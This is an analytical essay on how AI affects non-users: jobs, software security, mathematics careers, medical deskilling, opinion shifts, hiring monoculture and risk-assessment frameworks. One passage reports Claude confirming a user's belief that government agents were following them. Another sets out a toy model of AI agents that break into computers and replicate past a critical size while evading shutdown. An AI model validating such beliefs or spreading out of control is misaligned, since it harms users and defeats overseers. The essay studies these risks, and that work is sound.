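People could lose work to AI without using it themselves, but firms report very little job loss from AI. In a Census Bureau survey between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Tabarrok points out that the answers two years earlier were much the same. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity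 at their firm in the past three years, although 69% of the firms used it.

These are real null results from large samples, but they are limited for this purpose because both surveys asked firms about their own use of AI. A translation agency that shrank because its clients had started using chatbots could truthfully answer that its own use of AI had eliminated no jobs.

Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs compared whole industries instead. They found that where more firms use AI, employment outside manufacturing tends to grow more slowly and unemployment tends to be higher. In June they estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, which is small in a workforce of more than 160 million. The comparison would capture effects like those on the translation agency, but also any unrelated problems in the industries that adopted AI first.

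Counts of layoffs are less useful. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on employment probably didn't fall by 97% in five months, so the count probably depends a lot on what employers choose to blame. The count also leaves out jobs that firms never advertised.

AI's clearest effect on employment so far has been to create jobs, largely for people who don't need AI for their work. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. These jobs, such as wiring a data centre, end when the building is finished.

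### Software flaws

Computer security gives stronger evidence that AI affects people who don't use it. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to break in. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which can search code for such mistakes much faster than people.

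Software maintainers then have to fix the flaws that AI finds. In a public list of flaws found by Anthropic's models, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Infosecurity Magazine*. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers, and they get these reports even if they have never used AI. People who use the software, such as a dentist, also have to install the updates even if they have never used AI.

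The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that attackers are not yet turning a larger share of the new discoveries into attacks. But the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, from fewer than 700 last year to roughly 1,400 this year.

It is unclear whether everyone is less safe as a result. Most of these flaws were in the software before AI found them, and a fixed flaw can't hurt anyone who installs the update. The danger is greatest between discovery and repair, so the number of unfixed flaws matters more than the total found. People who don't use AI are affected either way, and they may eventually be better off.

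### Young mathematicians

AI has probably reached further into the core work of mathematics than of any other profession. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. About 76% expected more trouble getting an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

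One respondent described a laboratory whose members had agreed to use very little AI on a problem. After they presented the problem to a visiting graduate student, the student privately sent the head of the laboratory a proof written by an AI, so AI solved the problem despite the group's agreement.

There are also signs that opting out is becoming a disadvantage. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article on the survey, reports that more than half of the respondents who use AI in their research don't enjoy using it, and that about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription. It attributes the spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. That is plausible, but people also pay for useful things they don't enjoy, such as dental work, and nobody has asked these mathematicians what they would pay for everyone to give up AI together.

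In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT propose that mathematics departments stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when hiring. A paper used to show that its author could find and prove a result. As with cover letters, it shows less now that a model can produce a decent one within an hour. Etingof and Gerovitch also ask departments to respect mathematicians who refuse to use AI, whom they call "AI-vegan", but those mathematicians' papers lose value as evidence too.

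The survey is weak evidence about the job market. It spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues say nobody should treat it as rigorous data collection. It measured expectations, so it can't show whether universities are hiring fewer mathematicians. Its headline percentages also combine answers from people who use AI heavily and people who hardly use it.

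It is also already out of date. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written results on 6 October, and every answer came in before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. DeepTech reports that, around the time of that proof, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem independently for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript.

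### Doctors working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who are used to this help perform without it.

The study included 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland and covered only colonoscopies they performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

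Other explanations are possible. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and the patients who had unassisted procedures in the second period may have differed from those in the first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also mentions seasonal variation, and reports no other study with direct evidence that medical AI had reduced doctors' skills. Some evidence also points the other way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result of a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal".

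The AI also helps while it is switched on. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. The improvement was clear among experts but not among less experienced doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that more recent studies in ordinary practice have cast doubt on the benefit.

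If both the Polish and Danish results are right, patients are better off while the AI is working and worse off when it isn't. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade, as people did when they gave up navigating by the stars for satellite navigation. But the hospital should know that it is making the trade, and that doing so could make the system harder to drop.

Any decline in skill is in the doctors who use AI. It would harm their patients, but the Polish study gives no reason to think that a doctor who never works with AI gets worse at finding adenomas.

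### Opinions and judgement

Sacasas worried that AI alters the judgement of even careful people. The closest tests of this are experiments with writing assistants. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested words as they typed and that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue the assistant's side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved the same way. Many of them didn't notice the assistant's slant.

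Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, extended this to topics such as the death penalty in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

That last result is better evidence than Sacasas's own anecdotes for his claim that knowing about the problem doesn't protect people. But knowing about a bias is only one part of being careful. Another is writing a first draft alone, which nobody in the experiments had done. The researchers also slanted the assistants on purpose and measured opinions soon afterwards, so the results show that an assistant can shift opinions, but not how much ordinary assistants do or how long the shift lasts.

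AI can also move people's beliefs towards the truth. Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The chatbot's influence was at least as strong as in the writing experiments, but most people would call this change an improvement.

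In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for harm in the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were following them. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600.

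The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations about software made up about 40% of all use, and under 1% of them had that potential.

The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The ratings are also rough: they fell within one step of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale, one step can separate a mild case from a moderate one. The study also has no comparison group, and nobody knows how often friends, for example, tell people that their ex is a narcissist.

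The most worrying finding is that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. A company that trained its models to win users' approval could therefore make the distortion worse without intending to.

All of this is about users, and the worst cases involve people who were clearly not being careful. Some repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and sent its answers word for word. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether careful users are safe. It does describe a way that distorted judgement could affect non-users. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with AI users before they compete with AI working alone. If people with distorted judgement produce more work at lower cost, their work could crowd out everyone else's. This is a hypothesis that can't be tested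 with the conversations in the study.

### Is everything becoming more alike?

A person who asks a chatbot for ideas can't tell whether thousands of others got the same ones, so only a comparison across many people can show whether AI makes ideas more alike. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch did this in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). In one of the experiments they examined, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

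Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha studied how AI suggestions affected the writing style of 118 people from India and the United States. Participants wrote about subjects such as their favourite food or festival, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Indian participants also saved less time than the Americans did, partly because the suggestions suited them less well.

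In a 2025 review of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, Niklas Holzner and colleagues found that people working with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people working alone, by about 0.27 standard deviations. But their ideas were less varied, by about 0.86 standard deviations. This closely matches the fourth criterion, because each person could be right to use AI while the group ends up with a narrower range of ideas to choose from.

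But the result depends on how people use AI, and seeing an AI's idea seems to have a different effect from submitting one. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues ran an experiment in which more than 800 people in over 40 countries saw a few example ideas before thinking of their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more or less creative.

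These experiments measured what people produced with AI's help or just after seeing its ideas. It is harder to establish whether people who don't use AI also become more alike. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of recorded academic talks and podcast episodes, and found that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. Some speakers may have picked up the words from other people, but others may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote. A change in vocabulary also doesn't show that people think more alike.

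### Where AI meets the criteria

The evidence is much stronger in some domains than in others. The entries below are judgements, and "not measured" means no study described here tested the point.

| Domain | Affects non-users | Exit cost rises with adoption | Changes abilities, norms or options | Effects appear only in aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online job applications | Yes | Probably | Yes | Mostly |
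| Early-career mathematics | Probably | Probably | Yes | Partly |
| Software security | Yes | Not measured | Yes, for maintainers | Partly |
| Colonoscopy | Only as patients | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Personal advice from chatbots | Not measured | Not measured | For a small minority | No |
| Writing and brainstorming | Weak evidence | Not measured | Yes, for users | Yes |

AI already acts as an environment in online job applications, and probably in early-career mathematics. In software security, it clearly affects everyone who runs a program, though it may make them safer. In medicine and personal advice, the studies mostly show AI acting as a tool that changes its users. The evidence is weakest that going without AI is getting harder. The best measurement so far comes from Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that parents would pay more for a teenager's AI subscription if most other teenagers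 used AI.

None of these effects is close to a loss of control. Freelancer.com can change its limits on bids, mathematics departments can hold oral examinations, and hospitals can make their doctors do some colonoscopies without AI. Gradual disempowerment also requires that employers and governments stop needing people, and they still depend heavily on people in an economy where generative AI is used for 6.3% of work hours.

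How fast that could change is hard to predict. The earlier example of delegating firms suggests that a shift can be well under way before most managers notice. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7% over the next three years. But businesses have underestimated even their own adoption, which is now 2.3 percentage points higher than they expected six months ago. In mathematics, Terence Tao estimated in October that people and AI together would prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050, DeepTech reports, and the proof came a month later.

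## What assessments built on the tool framing miss

A standard risk assessment would miss several effects that researchers have found in hiring and mathematics. The assessor usually specifies a system, a user and a purpose, then tests whether the system fails at that purpose or whether the user could do harm with it. A hospital might test whether a program finds tumours in a set of scans, and a laboratory might test whether its chatbot helps a criminal break into a bank. This is the right approach for many questions.

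### A trial that suits its question

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working without an instructor on tasks such as keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

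Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

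The trial is better at ruling out a huge benefit than a modest one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models have improved a great deal since.

But the design suits the question of what one person can do with a tool that she couldn't do without it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large enough difference between them can be attributed to AI. It also helps that a chatbot in one room can't affect the cells in another. Statisticians call this "no interference", meaning that treating one participant doesn't change anyone else's result.

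The trial also shows that the tool framing can cover harm to people who never use AI. Most victims of a dangerous virus would be non-users, but an assessor can account for them by studying the person who might make the virus, because the harm depends on what that person manages to do.

A similar trial would work less well for cover letters, because 77 letters are too few to change what employers infer from a letter. Once millions of people have chatbots, a researcher would mostly want to measure interference.

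### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Union's AI Act mostly sorts systems by what they are for. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells companies to first ask whether a product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. In the Commission's text of the Act, *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

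The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes to the high-risk category. The first covers products that already need an outside safety check, and AI that serves as a safety component in them. The second covers listed uses, such as recruitment. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because its provider intends it only for a narrow procedural task or to improve work that a person has already finished. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

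Sorting products by purpose is practical because a company knows what its product is for before selling it, whereas it can't know how many of its customers' rivals will buy the same thing. But a product with a harmless purpose can still have large effects. Freelancer.com's letter-writing button helps applicants write and doesn't select anybody, so it probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Yet tailored letters became less useful even to workers who didn't use the button.

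The Act goes further with the most capable general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to assess. Since August 2025, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required their providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" across the Union, including foreseeable harm to society as a whole. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) or in some other way. The code lists interactions with other AI systems and the number of users among the possible sources of risk. It also includes concentration of power and threats to economic security among the risks companies should consider.

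These rules cover far more than one user with one purpose, but three features limit what companies can find by following them. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so an ordinary model could screen applicants for every employer in Europe without counting as a systemic risk. Each company assesses its own model and can't see much of what its rivals' models do. The code names only four risks that every company signing it must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. "Loss of control" in the code means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but gradual disempowerment could happen with models that anyone in charge could switch off.

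In *How the Electric Toothbrush, Search Engine, Smartphone, Social Media and Artificial Intelligence*, Krupiy (2024) criticises the Act from the standpoint of media ecology. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand "faults or inconsistencies" that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Krupiy objects that this requirement leaves out the harm that several systems can do together when each works properly. A product that poses little risk alone might also pose much more when combined with others. For instance, what people do online can become data for a system that decides whether they get a loan or a job.

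Krupiy has found a real gap, and the letter-writing button is a good example of it. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse does mention interaction with other AI systems, but only where it leads to a use the provider didn't intend. Krupiy is less convincing on how much this gap matters, because she doesn't measure how much a toothbrush adds to anyone's power over its owner. She also suggests that a law that took effects on society seriously would ban every use of AI likely to entrench inequality. To enforce that ban, a regulator would have to predict the combined effects that she says are so hard to see.

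### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) identified this gap in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They noted that analysts usually divided the risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use technology.

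One of their examples is the First World War. Some historians think that railways helped cause it, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Railways could have had this effect without any accident or misuse. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If it made hidden missiles easier to find, a country might fear losing its own and strike first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve AI at all, so an assessor would have no faulty system to examine.

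Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a harm would still have happened if one person or company had behaved better. If a careful engineer or an honest user would have prevented it, it makes sense to look at that person. In other cases, someone else would have done much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off.

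People have since disagreed about whether "structural" describes a separate kind of risk. It can mean risk that arises from incentives and relations among actors rather than from any one accident or misuse. The best-known example doesn't fit that definition neatly, because it was an accident with a structural cause. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

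*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, asking what proportion of the danger from AI is structural makes no sense, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger. In a later comment, the post's author called the categories mostly a confusing abstraction. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often all three.

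Others argued about blame. The AI researcher David Krueger complained that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when the developers should have known better, and he often prefers to call such risks structural (*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, 2023). The researcher Rohin Shah replied that "structural" excuses people more, because it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault, while people who call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents still blame Boeing. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that if people talk about accidents, they will think developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

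For a risk assessor, it seems more useful to treat structure as a kind of cause than as a separate category of risk. She can then ask how much of the risk would remain if Uber had behaved perfectly, without having to decide which category the crash belongs in. This particular crash wouldn't have happened, but other companies would still be under similar pressure. If Freelancer.com had behaved perfectly, applicants would still have had ChatGPT. The category's one good use is as a checklist reminder that harm can occur when nobody intends it and nothing breaks.

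### Ten employers, one error rate

Testing each AI system separately can miss a harm. Suppose, for example, that ten employers each screen applicants with AI, and each screen wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. A qualified applicant applies to all ten.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. More generally, if the employers share $m$ models whose errors are independent, the chance is $0.1^m$. The table shows what to expect if 100,000 qualified people apply to all ten.

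| Models in use | Error rate of each screen | Wrong rejections in total | People whom all ten wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, one per employer | 10% | 100,000 | Almost certainly none |
| Five, each shared by two employers | 10% | 100,000 | About 1 |
| Two, each shared by five employers | 10% | 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| One, shared by all | 10% | 100,000 | About 10,000 |

An auditor who tested any one of these screens would find a 10% error rate in every row. Adding up the ten audits wouldn't reveal a difference either, because the total number of wrong rejections is the same. Only their distribution across applicants differs. With ten independent models, about 65% of applicants get at least one wrong rejection, but nearly all of them pass other screens, whereas with one model, 90% get none and 10% get all ten.

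A change that improves every employer's audit results can also make it more likely that a qualified person is rejected everywhere. Suppose recruiters at ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified people, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject a given qualified person is about one in ten million. If the employers all switch to the same model, which wrongly rejects 10%, each halves its errors, but that chance rises to one in ten. Real recruiters aren't fully independent, since many share the same prejudices.

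Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that it can be harmful even without a failure that affects every user at once. When firms judge candidates separately, one may hire a good candidate whom another overlooked. If they all adopt the same algorithm, they lose that advantage and may end up with worse staff overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's judgement. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company uses the same system and the same criteria, so each applicant gets an interview everywhere or nowhere.

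The example above leaves out the number of jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, a shared ranking doesn't leave more people without work. The first firm hires the people at the top, and the next goes further down the same list. So someone rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, and monoculture mostly changes who misses out.

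That is a good objection to using the example to predict unemployment. The table applies best when a screen has a pass mark and employers would rather leave a post empty, or search again, than consider someone who scores below it. Even if the number of posts is fixed, it may matter that the same people keep being rejected. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that excluding people in this way across many employers is unfair to them even if the system is highly accurate overall.

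### Do real models make the same mistakes?

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore checks how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The study also simulates a labour market in which firms screen résumés with the same model or with different ones. According to a later paper on hiring, some applicants were rejected by every model, so buying from different suppliers may not make employers' decisions independent.

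That later paper, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), tested ten models, each from a different company, on thousands of choices between two invented applicants for the same job. It tested each model twice, as a "base" model that has only learned to predict text and after the further training that makes it useful as an assistant. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Random choices would have excluded about 1% of applicants. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the trained models excluded 17.3%.

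Most of the increase probably came from an improvement in the trained models, which gave more weight to skills, job history and education and so agreed more often on who was the better candidate. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. The models excluded 20.1% of applicants in the older group, compared with 14.5% in the younger group. Each company could find an age bias by testing its own model, but it couldn't see that its competitors' models had moved in the same direction.

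These figures don't measure the share of people AI will keep out of work. In every comparison, one of the two applicants had to lose, and all ten models saw the same pair. The profiles were short and lacked the free text of a real résumé, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied records of about 4.2 million real job applications from between 2018 and 2022. The applications went to 156 employers that all used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. The software didn't recommend about 42% of applications, which usually meant that no person looked at them.

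The software rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. If every application had independently had a 42% chance of rejection, those rates would have been about 3% and one in 6,000. This comparison is rough because some positions had higher rejection rates than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for each position's rate and still found more repeated rejection than expected by chance. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, most of which probably didn't share a software supplier.

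The study measured repeated rejection, not repeated error. Someone rejected by ten models may have been unsuited to all ten jobs, and the researchers didn't test whether the games predict good work. To check whether such people had any chance elsewhere, they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. An applicant who kept trying would probably have passed eventually, but she would have had to apply for about 25 positions instead of 10 to bring her risk of failing every screen below 0.1%.

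The same records also show the risk of looking only at aggregate results. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants. The ratio between these rates is 0.90, and American regulators start to suspect discrimination when it is below 0.8. But when the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions. In this case, testing one system for one purpose found a problem that the combined figures did not show.

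### Can a better assessment fix this?

Defenders of the tool framing can reply that none of this requires a new theory of what AI is. An assessor who knows about correlated errors can test for them. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators run standard audits to measure how closely different firms' biases match. A regulator could send the same 1,000 test applications through every major screener and publish the share that all of them reject. Bommasani and colleagues have shown that this is practical, since a computer, unlike a recruiter, can repeat its decisions on demand.

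Assessors can also test for dependence. An employer could switch its AI screener off for a week each year and see whether anyone still knows how to choose a shortlist.

Effects on third parties are harder to measure, but researchers can do it by varying the share of people who get a tool from town to town, then comparing people without it across towns. Bruno Crépon and colleagues used this method in a 2013 study of help for young jobseekers in France. The people who got help found stable jobs more often, but some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to jobseekers who didn't get it. In a trial that compared only individuals, that loss would have counted as part of the benefit of the help.

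An assessor who uses the tool framing can still find these effects, but the framing gives her no particular reason to look for them, and the companies that do most of the testing have little reason to pay for looking. If she adds correlation, dependence and third parties to her checklist, then whatever she calls the result, she is using questions from the environment framing.

Even this improved assessment would miss some effects. The French method needs towns where few people have the tool. But ChatGPT reached almost everywhere at once, and a town without it would still receive job applications, news and software from places that have it. Researchers can sometimes compare the same market before and after the tool arrived, but only if they began collecting data early enough.

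An assessor also has to know which systems to test together. Ten résumé screeners are an obvious group, but a letter-writing button and a reputation score are a much less obvious one. No company or agency could test every combination of AI products. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience helps because a society can prepare to cope with harms that nobody predicted, though it still has to notice them.

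The hardest effect to catch is a change in the assessor's standard. The example of the ten employers assumed that someone could tell who was qualified without relying on the screener. Pymetrics trained each model to recognize good applicants using data on at least 50 people already doing the job. If an employer has used such a screener for ten years, most of those people will have passed it. An assessor who then checks the screener against the employer's best staff may find almost no mistakes, because the people it wrongly rejected never got the chance to do the job well.

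## What assessments built on the environment framing miss

Bill Hilf, a former technology executive who chairs the board of the research institute Ai2, recommends in an opinion essay for GeekWire that assessors study the conditions around products instead of testing the products one by one. He argues that nobody regulates an ecosystem by inspecting individual organisms, so regulators should look at what determines whether the whole system recovers from a failure. For example, a hospital would have to prove that it could still function without a model before relying on one. As a precedent, he cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. Southwest Airlines was largely unaffected because it didn't use CrowdStrike's software.

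That test is useful, and few product audits include it. But assessments built on the environment framing can overlook a single AI system that matters more than overall conditions. Doctors inspect individual organisms for a similar reason, since one new virus can matter more than the general health of the population.

### Treating AI agents as a population

Some researchers have tried to quantify the comparison with ecology. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. A separate population model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) shows how such a calculation can work for AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents.

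Suppose $N$ agents work together on a break-in and succeed with probability $p(N)$. If they succeed, they add an average of $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, a fraction $\mu$ of the agents disappears, for instance because somebody finds them and shuts them down. The expected change in their number is then

$$N\,[\kappa\,p(N)-\mu]$$

so the population grows when $p(N)$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If the agents worked separately, each one's chance of success would be the same however many there were, and a large population would shrink just as a small one does. When they collaborate, more agents have a better chance, which creates a critical population size:

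$$N_{\text{crit}}=N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the size of a tested group, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its success rate, and $\beta$ measures how much extra agents help. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and $\beta$ is 0.035. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would conclude that the agents couldn't spread, but a population above about 463 would grow.

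To use the formula, a laboratory would need success rates for groups of several sizes, the number of agents that a successful break-in can support, and the rate at which defenders remove them. Small errors in $\beta$ change the threshold greatly. With the other numbers unchanged, doubling $\beta$ to 0.07 lowers the threshold to about 86 agents, and halving it raises the threshold to about 13,400. Laboratories also have little data for estimating $\beta$. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

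Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is near the threshold. They assume that the agents never run short of computers and that a large population loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. The second assumption seems doubtful, since 10,000 intruders are easier to notice than ten. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that the agents are trying to spread, and counting the agents wouldn't show whether they would try.

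### A review and a pathway model

*A Look at the Risks and Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the journal *Comunicar*, approaches AI through media ecology but makes little use of it in identifying risks. It takes eight scenarios from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, including weapons, disinformation, deception and power-seeking, and groups the dangers under malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and uncontrolled AI. Most of that list could have come from an assessment that treats AI as a tool or an agent.

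In the scenario closest to the environment framing, people hand over so many important tasks to AI that humanity loses the ability to govern itself. The review offers no way to measure this. It borrows McLuhan's idea that people should "cool down" an overheated technology and judges that AI has not overheated yet, but doesn't explain how to tell. Its remedies include AI literacy and legal liability for developers, which are reasonable but don't depend on media ecology.

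*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* is more precise because it divides each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose autonomy. The paper describes sudden loss of control as a direct path from the actions of one AI, and gradual loss as a complex path involving many AIs. These distinctions help an assessor decide where to intervene. People want AI to have general capabilities, so most measures against gradual loss have to target the event or the consequence, for instance by managing how employers adopt AI and making sure people who lose work have enough to live on.

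The model is qualitative and assigns no probabilities. It treats the harm from gradual loss of control as mostly limited to the people directly involved, which seems wrong for a process that would affect people who had never used AI. Its historical precedent is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices. Prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is a poor guide to a loss that might be permanent. An assessor would also have to justify each step of the path, because dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

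### Rare events and normal averages

The *Comunicar* review retells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported in September 1983 that American missiles were on their way. Petrov judged the report a false alarm and didn't pass it on. The review raises the question of what would have happened if an AI had been in command. Statistics on Soviet society at the time wouldn't help answer that, because the danger depended on one faulty system and one decision.

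An engineered pathogen presents the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations, enough to find problems that occur once in several thousand. If one conversation in a billion gave decisive help to somebody making a dangerous virus, a random sample of that size would have about a 0.15% chance of including it. Employment, trust and the variety of people's opinions could all look normal until the virus spread.

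*Why do we need social singularity?* makes a related criticism, that gradual scenarios mostly extend existing trends. A single catastrophe can permanently change a society's course, and no trend would have predicted it. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues is much more informative about pathogen risk than any social indicator.

Averages also hide mistakes that affect few people. If a medical chatbot recommended the wrong dose for a disease that affects one person in 100,000, national death rates would barely change, but a pharmacist with a list of test cases could find the error in an afternoon.

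### What a model is trying to do

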